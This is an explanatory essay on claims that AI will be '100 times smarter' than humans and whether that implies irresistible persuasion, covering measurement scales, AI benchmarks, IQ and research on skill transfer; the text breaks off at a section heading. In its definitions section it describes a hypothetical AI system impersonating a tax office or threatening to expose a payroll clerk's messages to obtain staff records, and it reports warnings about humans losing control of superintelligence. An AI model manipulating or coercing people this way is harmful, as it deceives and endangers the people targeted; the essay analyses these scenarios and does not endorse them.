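# Claims that AI will be "100 times smarter" than people: what they mean, whether ability carries over to persuasion, and how to test them

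## What does "100 times smarter" claim?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields. People who warn about it and people who promise it often say it will be 100 or 1,000 times smarter than a person. Some infer from this that it could talk anyone into giving up money or data. That inference depends on psychology and the theory of measurement at least as much as on computer science.

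On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a long post on X that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the passage at length. Wang gave no unit for the figure. It also isn't quite a forecast, since it is part of a sentence about what would be hard to imagine, and he added in a follow-up post that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

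Retellings changed the wording slightly. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes a system "1,000 times more capable" than humans, while ETV Bharat describes one "1,000 times smarter than a human". These may be different claims. A chief executive with a staff of 500 and a line of credit is more capable than she was as a student, but she is probably no smarter.

### The proof behind the warning

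Wang was reacting to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis released two days earlier by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. Alpöge said he had found the proof working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one straight line. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Business Today quoted Wang's view that many physicists would call the atomic bomb "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis".

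News outlets disagreed about whether the hypothesis had been proved. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote on 23 November that Alpöge's work was still unchecked. Common Dreams called the claim unverified. Outlook India said the hypothesis "remains unsolved" and cited an earlier, partial result of Claude's, while Business Today treated the matter as settled. Alpöge added to the confusion by mentioning a 250,000-page write-up, which he later said was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

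Business Today was the closest. Alpöge had published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 21 November, the day before Wang's post, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiles, that its final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Sutherland at MIT, logs acceptance by two such programs on the day of the release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, reports that his own checks on all 175,187 files found no errors.

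Nobody has an explanation yet. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements and proves none of them outright. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expected that understanding the proof would be arduous. The theorem has been proven, but mathematicians do not yet fully understand the proof. The reports conflict partly because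 "solved" can refer to either step.

Wang built an argument on this. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to do very well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Wang took this as a sign that raw intelligence was no longer what limited AI, because the hardest AIME problems, he reasoned, demand more intellect than the daily work of most engineers or business people. The models instead lacked context and know-how, and two years of work supplied much of both. Now the models have helped with what may be the hardest problem of all. Raj quotes Wang as saying that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding". He concluded that the models will be clever enough to automate that too, and to speed up biology, weapons research and economics.

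His conclusion was about control, but the popular worry about persuasion follows the same reasoning, that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis will surely have no trouble getting a clerk to reveal a password.

### What the words mean

"Superintelligence" has no agreed technical threshold, as Outlook India points out. Elon Musk wrote that it "has arrived" on the same day Wang wrote that it was arriving; Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns* covered both posts. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it slightly less strictly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.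 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, speaks of AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way".

Good's and Zuckerberg's definitions cover every field. If persuading people counts as an intellectual activity, then a superintelligence is by their definitions more persuasive than every human. We can't infer from this whether the systems that Meta or Anthropic build will ever be superintelligent. Bostrom's "virtually" allows for an exception, although he expected a superintelligence to be skilled at social manipulation.

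General intelligence is whatever makes a person or system good at many kinds of task rather than just one. A pocket calculator lacks it because it is good only at arithmetic.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether honestly or dishonestly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. Suppose an AI system, the persuader, wants the staff records that a payroll clerk, the target, looks after. If it truthfully explains that the tax office needs them by Friday, that is honest persuasion. If it poses as the tax office, that is manipulation. If it threatens to publish the clerk's private messages, that is coercion, because the threat makes refusing worse for him than it was before. An honest trade instead makes agreeing more attractive, because the buyer pays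 a fair price for something the seller is free to sell.

Coercion and trade change what the target's choices lead to, while persuasion changes only how the target sees those choices. A promise of payment that the persuader doesn't intend to keep therefore counts as manipulation, because it doesn't change the clerk's real options. If the system breaks into the server and copies the records, it hasn't persuaded anyone. These distinctions matter because a system with a large bank balance or a talent for hacking could collect a lot of money and data without being good at persuasion.

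### Three premises

The popular argument usually arrives in one breath. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. Intelligence is a quantity that can grow by multiplication, so "100 times smarter" states how much of it a system has.
2. A system with that much intelligence is able in every field, and influence over people is one of the fields.
3. People, experts included, cannot resist a persuader that able.

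Wang's sentence includes both a multiplier ("1000x") and a scope ("in every field"). He defends the scope by ranking problems by difficulty and arguing that whoever can solve the hardest ones can also solve the easier ones, given some know-how and what he calls "plumbing".

Others who were just as alarmed by the proof claimed less. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades. He expected the proof's methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", and stressed that this includes making AI better at making AI. That covers a lot, but not every field, and whether it includes persuasion is a further question.

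The claim that people cannot resist persuasion by such an AI is about people, so even a very hard proof in number theory is not evidence for or against it.

### Four things "smarter" can mean

Bostrom distinguished systems that are superior in speed, in numbers and in quality. Quality is worth splitting further into doing what people do but better, and doing what people cannot do at all. That gives four meanings of "smarter", and "100 times" means something different for each.

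The simplest interpretation is that the AI thinks 100 times faster. If it otherwise thought like a competent person, it would do a 40-hour week's work in 24 minutes. It could use that speed to prepare to persuade someone, for example by studying years of the clerk's public posts before answering his first message. But the clerk would read no faster, and the answer might be no better than one a person would have written given a week.

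"100 times smarter" could also mean more copies of the AI. A hundred copies can hold a hundred conversations at once, but unless they pool what they learn, each person they try to persuade still faces one persuader of ordinary skill.

"100 times" has a clear meaning for time and headcount because both have a true zero. The meaning is less clear when "smarter" means giving better answers to problems that people already work on. The AIME has 15 questions, so a student who gets 14 right can improve by only one. A persuader that was smarter in this sense would choose better arguments than a good human persuader and make fewer blunders, but it's not clear what a hundredfold improvement would be. Whether any scale of ability could support such a ratio is a question for measurement theory.

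Finally, a system might solve problems that no human can solve, with any amount of time or help. The Riemann proof brings this reading to mind but fits it only loosely. No human had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, but that doesn't show that no human could. Claude also didn't work alone. By Alpöge's account, in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for the step that fails for whole numbers. Claude then worked out the crucial details, and near the end it "far outpaced me". In persuasion, the equivalent would be a system that could persuade someone whom no human could have persuaded, whatever they said.

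Wang's post mixes these. He wrote of fields accelerating "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor", which is mostly about speed, and of "an alien mind that we don't understand", which is not about speed. It is unclear from "1000x" alone which of them the number multiplies.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, argued in 2026 that "smarter" does not refer to a single scale. On a single scale, one of any two minds would rank higher or both would rank equally, whatever the task. But whether a fine number theorist is smarter than a fine hostage negotiator depends on the task. If Riemer and Peter are right, there is no quantity for "100 times smarter" to be a multiple of. Wang's inference from the Riemann hypothesis to everything else would also fail, because ranking problems by sheer intellectual demand assumes the same single scale.

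Someone can accept that there is no single scale of intelligence and still hold that a future system will be far ahead of people on each of many scales, including negotiation. Good's definition is already based on activities rather than a quantity. But this version of the claim has to be defended field by field, and success in mathematics no longer automatically counts as evidence for the other fields.

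### "Some people" and "anyone"

Two conclusions tend to travel together under the phrase "it could talk people into anything", and they need very different support.

One claim is that such a system could get money or data from some people. Human swindlers do this every day, so the system needs only about a swindler's skill and enough people to try it on. The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a quantity that can be multiplied, or people in general to be helpless. It needs only a small part of the premise about every field, that the system can influence people about as well as an ordinary human can. Running more copies can make the damage large without any gain in skill. In an invented example where the copies write to a million people and one in 1,000 gives in, 1,000 people lose their money even though the system fails 99.9% of the time.

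The other conclusion is that the system could get money or data from anyone. This requires its ability to carry over to persuasion at a level far above the best human, which is what "superpersuasion" means. It also requires that no one can resist, because one person who would refuse every possible message makes the conclusion false. Of the four readings, only the last is the kind of claim that could support this conclusion, since speed and numbers don't help against someone whom no message would persuade.

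The multiplier's role is less obvious. One could replace the number with "far more persuasive than any human" and keep the conclusion, but the number makes the last step seem easier. A person who turns down the best human persuader might also turn down one 100 times as good, and ruling that out requires an independent fact about where human resistance ends. Without the number, the argument rests almost entirely on the claim about resistance.

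A claim that an AI could persuade "anyone" should specify whether it means each person or at least one person in a group, how many attempts the AI gets, and what it is asking for. Suppose 20 employees can open the staff records, and each has a 5% chance of falling for a given approach, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 64%, so the persuader is more likely than not to succeed against the firm, even though any given employee would refuse 19 times out of 20. Repeated attempts can have a similar effect, as when a persuader returns to the same person every week for a year. The request matters too, because people will give out a date of birth more readily than they will hand over a pension.

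## Can intelligence be measured so that "100 times" means something?

The popular argument assumes that intelligence can be multiplied, but only some quantities can be. Psychologists have had a standard way to tell which ones since 1946, when S. S. Stevens, an experimental psychologist at Harvard, sorted measurement scales into four types. He classified each scale by how far its numbers could be changed without losing any of the facts they record.

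On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale records only order, like the finishing places in a race, where the runner in second place may be a second or an hour behind the winner. An interval scale has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so one can multiply all the numbers by the same positive amount and also shift them all up or down. A ratio scale has a true zero, the point at which there is none of the thing being measured, so one can multiply the numbers but not shift them. Converting metres to feet, for example, multiplies every length by the same number, so a plank twice as long as another stays twice as long.

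Temperature shows why ratios can mislead on a scale without a true zero. If it was 10°C yesterday and is 20°C today, the Celsius figure has doubled. In Fahrenheit, the temperature rose from 50° to 68°, or 36%. In kelvin, whose zero is the lowest possible temperature, it rose from 283 to 293, or about 3.5%. The doubling is a result of where the Celsius scale puts its zero. Ratios between temperature changes, however, are the same on every one of these scales. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is twice as much warming as from 10°C to 15°C, even when both are converted to Fahrenheit.

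"100 times smarter" needs a scale of smartness with equal units and a true zero. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts some common AI measurements into Stevens's types. A place on a leaderboard is ordinal. A capability score inferred statistically from test results is an interval measure, at least in the hypothetical case he gives. His ratio examples are training time, energy consumption and the number of parameters in a model, which are all inputs to an AI system. "100 times the computing power" is therefore a clear claim about an input, but how much ability the extra power adds is a separate question.

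Perrier shares Riemer and Peter's worry about a single scale and warns that even an ordinal scale may not be achievable.

### What an IQ score records

An IQ score, the obvious candidate for measuring smartness, is a rank rather than a quantity. The tester counts correct answers, compares that count with those of a reference sample of the same age, and converts the person's position into a score on a bell curve. By convention, the curve's average is 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. On this scale, about one person in 260 scores above 140, and about 2% score below 70.

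This procedure doesn't make an IQ of 140 twice an IQ of 70. Had psychologists chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would have scored about 767 and 300, and we might say that one was two and a half times as smart as the other. An IQ of zero is a point far down the bell curve where almost nobody is expected to score, not the absence of intelligence. It is doubtful that IQ points are even equal units of intelligence, because the conversion would produce a bell curve from almost any set of raw counts.

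The raw counts behind test scores do have true ratios. If one person can repeat back twelve digits and another only six, the first has repeated twice as many. But it doesn't follow that she has twice the memory, since the twelfth digit is presumably harder to hold on to than the sixth.

IQ expresses how rare a score is among people, so the size of the population limits how high the scale can meaningfully go. On the standard curve, about one person in eight billion scores above 195, so that is roughly the highest score the world's living population could support. Real tests have much lower ceilings because publishers calibrate them on samples of a few thousand people. Taken literally, "100 times smarter than the average person" would mean an IQ of 10,000, which is 660 standard deviations above the average. The bell curve implies that such a person would be one in a number with more than 94,000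 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits, so no population could ever be large enough to give that score a meaning.

An AI system can still take an IQ test, but scoring above everyone in the reference sample shows only that it outscored that sample. Psychologists also dispute how far the scores reflect a single ability, the g factor. In addition, the questions people find hard need not be the ones machines find hard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) raises the objection that any common scale for the two is "wishful thinking" for this reason. If that is right, there is no scale on which an AI could be "100 times smarter than a human", regardless of whether such a scale would have the true zero that a ratio requires.

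### One advance, several multiples

People who track AI progress mostly use other measures. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of computer tasks, most of them in software. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long the tasks that the model completes half the time take people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes, about 91 times as long, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

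Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Over the same period, the highest score on that index rose 22%, from 125.8 to 153.4.

Nothing has gone wrong here. Both organisations were measuring much the same progress. The index gives a small multiple because its zero is arbitrary, as one can see from the model behind it, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out in a single equation:

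score = S(α × (C − D))

Here C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α adjusts for how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and S is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. Capability enters only through the gap C − D. Add 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty, and the equation predicts exactly the same scores. One may therefore put the zero anywhere, and the multiple changes each time:

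| Way of stating the advance | GPT-4 | Late 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, in minutes | 3.5 | 320 | 91 |
| The same horizon, in doublings from one minute | 1.8 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Epoch's index | 125.8 | 153.4 | 1.2 |
| Epoch's index with 125 subtracted throughout | 0.8 | 28.4 | 35.5 |

If its zero were set at about 125.5, Epoch's index would give a multiple of about 91, the same as METR's. Researchers who build such scores seem well aware that the multiple depends on where the zero is set. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) bases a price index for AI services on a capability score with an arbitrary zero and unit, and constructs the index so that neither affects the result. *Messier* (2026) compares its ability scale with Epoch's by rank order alone and finds a correlation of 0.84 across 74 models.

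METR's 91 is harder to dismiss, because time has a true zero and 320 minutes is 91 times 3.5 minutes. (A correction METR published in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which could reduce the multiple to about 73.) But the 91-fold growth is in task length. If we assume, as a simplification, that a model makes fatal errors at a steady rate as it works, a horizon of 3.5 minutes means it gets through any given minute's worth of work 82% of the time, and a horizon of 320 minutes means 99.8%. On that assumption, reliability per minute improved by about a fifth.

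Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a similar point with an extreme case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He compares METR's time horizon to the mean time between failures in engineering, which goes to infinity, without paradox, when a machine's reliability reaches 100%. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection. Ord thinks it is unclear whether such a system would be as intelligent as a human, because it might still be poor at learning from few examples, learning on the job, or coming up with new ideas.

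The figure of 91 also compares one AI system with an older one. The scale uses human working time as its unit, but no person has a score on it that an AI could exceed 100 times over. METR also can't currently measure a much larger multiple. As Ord noted in August 2026, its tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, and METR says that its present version can't estimate horizons beyond that. A model with 100 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at tasks that take people 533 hours, or about 13 working weeks, which is 33 times the 16-hour limit.

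### A hundred to one

Competitive games come closer to giving "100 times" a definite meaning. Chess organisations rate players on a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and only the difference between two ratings counts. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten:

odds = 10^(rating difference / 400)

A gap of 800 rating points therefore means odds of 100 to 1. If we count a draw as half a win, the stronger player should score about 100 points for every one the weaker player scores. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require a gap of 1,200 rating points.

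So "100 times better at chess" can make sense if it refers to odds rather than ratings. A player rated 2,800 is not just twice as good as one rated 1,400, since the formula puts the odds between them at more than 3,000 to 1.

Ord uses Elo to show how much depends on the choice of scale. Elo is the logarithm of a simpler quantity he calls strength, with some constants chosen to match an older rating system. A player's odds against an opponent are the ratio of their strengths. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially. Commentators sometimes conclude from the Elo trend that AI progress in chess is slower in kind than exponential progress elsewhere, but the same progress can be called linear or exponential depending on the scale.

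Ord argues that overall measures of AI have the same problem. Progress could be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another, or show increasing returns on one and diminishing returns on the other. Researchers seldom discuss which scale is more natural, and he leaves open whether there is "even a fact of the matter". I find this more damaging to the "100 times" claim than the lack of a zero. Someone who says that AI is improving exponentially towards 100 times human intelligence has picked a scale, usually without saying so.

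Ord also mentions a different measure, from François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC series of AI tests. Chollet holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. On that view, "100 times smarter" might mean learning the same skill from a hundredth of the examples. This is also a true ratio, but it compares numbers of examples, and a system could improve on it a hundredfold without ending up any more skilled.

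Odds are a limited measure of intelligence because they describe results, and a player can reach 100 to 1 through a small advantage on each of forty moves. They also depend on the game. Two adults who know how to play noughts and crosses will draw every time, so even a far more intelligent player cannot open up a rating gap over a competent opponent.

### Starting from the task

Two recent projects try to build a better scale by measuring how demanding tasks are and placing AI systems on the same scale according to the demands they can meet.

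*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics, each for a different kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A rater uses each rubric to give a question a level from 0, meaning no demand of that kind, to "5+", which has no upper limit. One example is a well-known puzzle from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. The puzzle may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

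A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The team then tested 15 language models on the questions and built a profile of each one by estimating the level it could handle for each kind of demand. If a model's logical reasoning is at level 2 and a question demands level 4, the profile predicts that the model will fail and shows why.

These scales have a meaningful zero, which IQ and Epoch's index lack. But their levels come from written descriptions, which makes equal units harder to establish, and it isn't obvious what would make a level-4 demand twice a level-2 one. A profile also has no single number to multiply, so anyone claiming "100 times" would have to say which scale they meant. Persuasion doesn't seem to be one of the scales. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the rubrics, lists 16, and the nearest are "mind modelling and social cognition" and "verbal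 expression". Persuasion presumably requires both, but so do other skills, such as writing novels. Zhou and colleagues designed their method so that others could add scales, so this gap may be fixable.

### Difficulty in bits

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the general scales, has since measured difficulty in bits, which he argues form a ratio scale (*Artificiality's First Exam*, 2026). One of his reasons is that scores like Epoch's depend on which systems and questions went into the calculation. Another is an old dispute in psychometrics. Some specialists hold that it is meaningful to say one student has twice another's odds of answering a question correctly. Others reply that the data would fit just as well after any change to the underlying ability scale that preserves order.

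His test consists of sequences that the examinee has to continue, as in an IQ test. Imagine solving one by brute force, trying every possible rule, simplest first, until one works. If the right rule takes *n* bits to write down, there are about 2ⁿ candidates of that length, and testing each takes some number of steps. The total cost of the search is roughly 2ⁿ multiplied by the number of steps. Taking the logarithm gives a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed in 1973:

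difficulty in bits = length of the rule in bits + log₂(steps needed to run it)

The measure uses the rule that makes this total smallest. Hernández-Orallo's innovation is to use a language model to measure the length of rules. The rules are hints in ordinary English, and a hint's length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to its words, given the part of the sequence already shown. A hint with a probability of one in eight is three bits long. If the model can continue the sequence without any hint, the first term is zero.

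One of his sequences alternates among Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The examinee sees 13 terms, including sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and has to supply the next five, starting with "umami". His main ruler, a small model called Qwen3-14B, failed when its hint was "basic tastes", because it continued as if there were only four and went back to "sweet". It succeeded with "5 basic tastes". That hint took 31.6 bits, and the model used 1,184 tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) to reach the answer, which adds 10.2 bits, for a total difficulty of 41.8 bits. The 12 examinees had three attempts each and got it right in 14 of the 36.

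The example also shows how a weak model can test much stronger ones when it has a hint that they don't.

Hernández-Orallo tested twelve models, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. With Qwen3-14B as the ruler for difficulty, 51 sequences passed all his checks. On those sequences, the models tended to be less accurate as difficulty in bits increased, with a correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For the ten tested models that Epoch also lists, the ranking by ability had a correlation of 0.76 with the ranking on Epoch's index.

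These are good results for a first attempt, though measuring difficulty in bits accounts for only part of the success. Counting the characters in the original description of each rule gives a correlation of −0.68. Hernández-Orallo answers that bits do better where it matters most. On the harder half of the sequences, for the six strongest examinees, the correlation is −0.48 for bits and −0.31 for character counts. The test also has only ten very hard sequences, those above 190 bits. Some Claude models refused so many questions that he used versions that pass refused questions to another model, so their scores partly reflect the other model's answers.

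Hernández-Orallo also checked whether the scale is a ratio scale. If bits have a true zero, changing the ruler should multiply everyone's ability by the same factor, as changing metres to feet does. If the zero is arbitrary, changing the ruler should also shift the scores, as changing Celsius to Fahrenheit does. He compared three language models as rulers. Abilities measured with one of them were about 1.46 times as large as those measured with Qwen3-14B, and he found no clear shift in any comparison. But the margin of error on the shift becomes wide without the two weakest examinees, and he presents the comparison only as a check on a possibility. The mathematics allows a shift, because it guarantees only that the lengths of a rule on two different machines differ by no more than a constant.

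### Two meanings of "100 times" in bits

If the bits form a ratio scale, "100 times" could mean either 100 times as many bits or 100 times as many search steps. These differ because the number of steps is 2 raised to the number of bits, so doubling the bits squares the steps. A 10-bit problem takes about a thousand steps, and a 20-bit problem takes about a million.

The fitted curves put Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87 bits and GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is less than twice as high, but it can handle problems that require roughly 10²² times as much search.

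If "100 times smarter" means being able to handle 100 times as much search as GPT-5.6 Sol, a system would need only 6.6 more bits. The test could barely detect that difference, because some of the measured abilities move by 6 bits when Hernández-Orallo changes a technical assumption in his curve-fitting. If it means having 100 times as many bits, the system would be at 16,000, about 42 times as high as the hardest sequence in the test, which is at 380.

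### Where persuasion would fit

Hernández-Orallo's score measures how well a system continues sequences in English, with content mostly from Western culture. He acknowledges these limits and suggests small games as a next step. The test involves no persuasion, so we could not tell from a score of 16,000 bits alone whether a system could persuade a payroll clerk to hand over staff records.

Persuading the clerk can also be seen as a search for a message that makes him say yes, but the formula is hard to apply here because it assumes that a wrong guess loses only time. The clerk remembers the last attempt and may have reported it. There may also be no message that works, in which case the difficulty is infinite and no finite ability is enough.

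Persuasion is simpler to measure if we go by its results. The share of people who comply has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful, but it also has a ceiling of 100%. If one persuader succeeds with 5 clerks in 100, another can be at most 20 times as successful. Odds have no such ceiling, which is also why they are useful in chess. The first persuader's odds are 5 to 95, and 100 times those odds would mean success with about 84 clerks in 100. At 1,000 times the odds, it would be about 98. Only experiments can show whether greater ability would raise the odds like this. Even if it did, no finite multiple of the odds would make success with every clerk certain.

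## Does ability in one field carry over to others in people?

The popular argument that an AI good at proving theorems will also be good at extracting passwords assumes that someone brilliant at one thing will be good at most others. Suppose a mathematics professor is also unusually good at haggling over the price of a car. People who are good at mathematics may tend to be good hagglers, for whatever reason. Or studying mathematics may have taught her to haggle, which is a stronger claim because it implies that other people who studied as hard would improve too. If she starts advising friends on which car to buy, a further question is whether she judges cars any better than they do. Psychologists have studied all three questions, and the answers differ.

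### Why test scores go together

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and also to be better at telling musical notes apart. The correlations between these abilities were all positive. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, while 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. Researchers have since found the same pattern of positive correlations in nearly every large collection of mental tests.

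Spearman's explanation was a single general ability, g, that every test draws on to some extent:

score = (loading × g) + a part specific to the test

If all scores are in standard deviations, the model predicts that the correlation between two tests will equal the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Among people with the same g, they shouldn't correlate at all. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for this vocabulary test. Across a broad set of tests, g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, so half or more comes from something else, even among IQ-type tests.

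The g factor statistically summarizes the correlations, and a single underlying ability is only one possible cause of them. Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, showed that many small processes could also produce them. If a mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random, any two tests will share about 25. Their scores will then correlate at about 0.5, even though the mind has no general ability. In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads more learns more words, which makes arithmetic word problems easier.

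Factor analysis, the method that extracts g, can't distinguish between such explanations if they lead to the same correlations. The philosopher Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, calls this problem unresolved and crucial, but his main complaint is that psychologists built the tests and the concept of intelligence to fit each other. When Lewis Terman revised his American IQ test in 1937, he judged the new version by how well it agreed with the old one. He and his co-author Maud Merrill also dropped tests that seemed unfair to one sex, which is partly why boys and girls had similar average scores. David Wechsler, who created the main rival test, criticised this circular validation but then relied on the same criteria himself. If test makers also kept only the tests that correlated with one another, g would be a product of their selection.

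Selection can't fully explain the correlations. Spearman published a year before the first IQ test appeared, so nobody had yet selected tests for him to use. In 1947, Louis Thurstone still described his separate abilities as correlated, even though he wanted them to replace g. Clark Wissler did find hardly any correlation among simple tests that Columbia University students took around 1900. But students at one university vary less in ability than people in general, which shrinks correlations.

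The objection is stronger against the claim that g covers everything. Akbay points out that IQ tests have leaned towards schoolwork from the beginning. The standard tests don't measure how well someone can persuade another person, so g alone can't show whether people who do well at vocabulary and arithmetic also tend to be persuasive.

### Does practice spread?

Transfer is improvement in one field that comes from training in another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the fields are similar and far transfer when they are not.

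In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901), people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the right answer after each guess. They improved a lot at this, but less at judging other shapes. Their accuracy was uneven even within the range of sizes they had practised. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only half that for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, this difference could be luck, but the paper's experiments produced more such jumps than luck would explain.

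The two psychologists concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two have elements in common. One participant carried the skill over to new shapes, apparently by noticing that their guesses tended to be too low and correcting for it, which helps with any shape. Proving theorems and persuading a payroll clerk may share a few elements, such as keeping track of what the other side has already conceded, but most of what a number theorist practises has no obvious use in persuading the clerk.

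Chess shows how narrow even great skill can be. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, each with about 25 pieces, for five seconds. The master then placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the amateur eight and the beginner four. With randomly arranged pieces, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

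Three players is a small sample, but the result matched earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Chase and Simon proposed that a master recognises familiar groups of four or five pieces and remembers each group as a single item. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns. De Groot had also found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them.

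Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled later studies and found that experts do remember random material from their own field better than novices do, a slight correction to the earlier account. This is probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. The advantage doesn't extend to unrelated material such as shopping lists.

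### Chess lessons and memory games

Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average, but Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, cast doubt on the hope of many schools and parents that chess or music lessons are the reason. They doubt it because better-designed experiments on these lessons tend to find smaller benefits.

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined ten meta-analyses of training programmes, including memory exercises, video games, music and chess. They measured how much more the trained people improved than the control group, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would be just under two IQ points. They also ran the analysis on only the studies with active controls, in which the control group did something else engaging and demanding. Without such controls, trained people may do better just because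 they expect to. They also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily than null ones.

| Type of transfer | All studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: memory training to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far: all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Far: music | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
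| Far: chess | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Only near transfer remains after the corrections. The chess figures are weak evidence by themselves, since only nine studies qualified and only three of those had active controls. For those three, the margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.25. The case against far transfer rests on the whole collection, in which the corrected effect of every kind of programme is close to zero.

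Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call the conclusion "crystal-clear", but not everyone accepts it. Passive and active control groups seem to do about equally well when researchers compare them directly, so it isn't certain that expectations explain the drop. The effect of music lessons is more disputed. *Cognitive enrichment through art*, a report of a trial with young children, agrees with a meta-analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues, who looked only at children learning to play an instrument and found a gain of 0.26 in cognitive skills and school achievement. Even on this more hopeful reading, the skills that improved included literacy and short-term memory, but not general intelligence or mathematics.

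These programmes lasted weeks or months, so they can't rule out that twenty years of mathematics has effects that a term of chess doesn't. Sala and colleagues accept that schooling has a modest but fairly consistent effect on test scores. They also explain that some people excel in several fields because able people learn each field faster. If so, the professor would probably become a good haggler sooner than most people, but she would have to practise haggling.

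### Experts outside their fields

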